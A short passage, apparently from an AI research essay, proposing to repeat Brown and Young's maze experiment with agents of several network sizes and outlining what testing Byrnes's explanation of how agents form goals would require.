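The easiest way to fill the gap would be to repeat Brown and Young's maze experiment with networks of several sizes. This should be feasible, since their agents trained for only three million steps per stage in mazes of eight squares by eight. Researchers would have to replace some of the tests because many of the choices between unfamiliar objects had no right answer. Even then, the agents could not reflect on their goals or make discoveries that changed their options. Testing Byrnes's explanation would require more sophisticated systems that keep learning during the experiment, with people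 correcting some of them more often than others.
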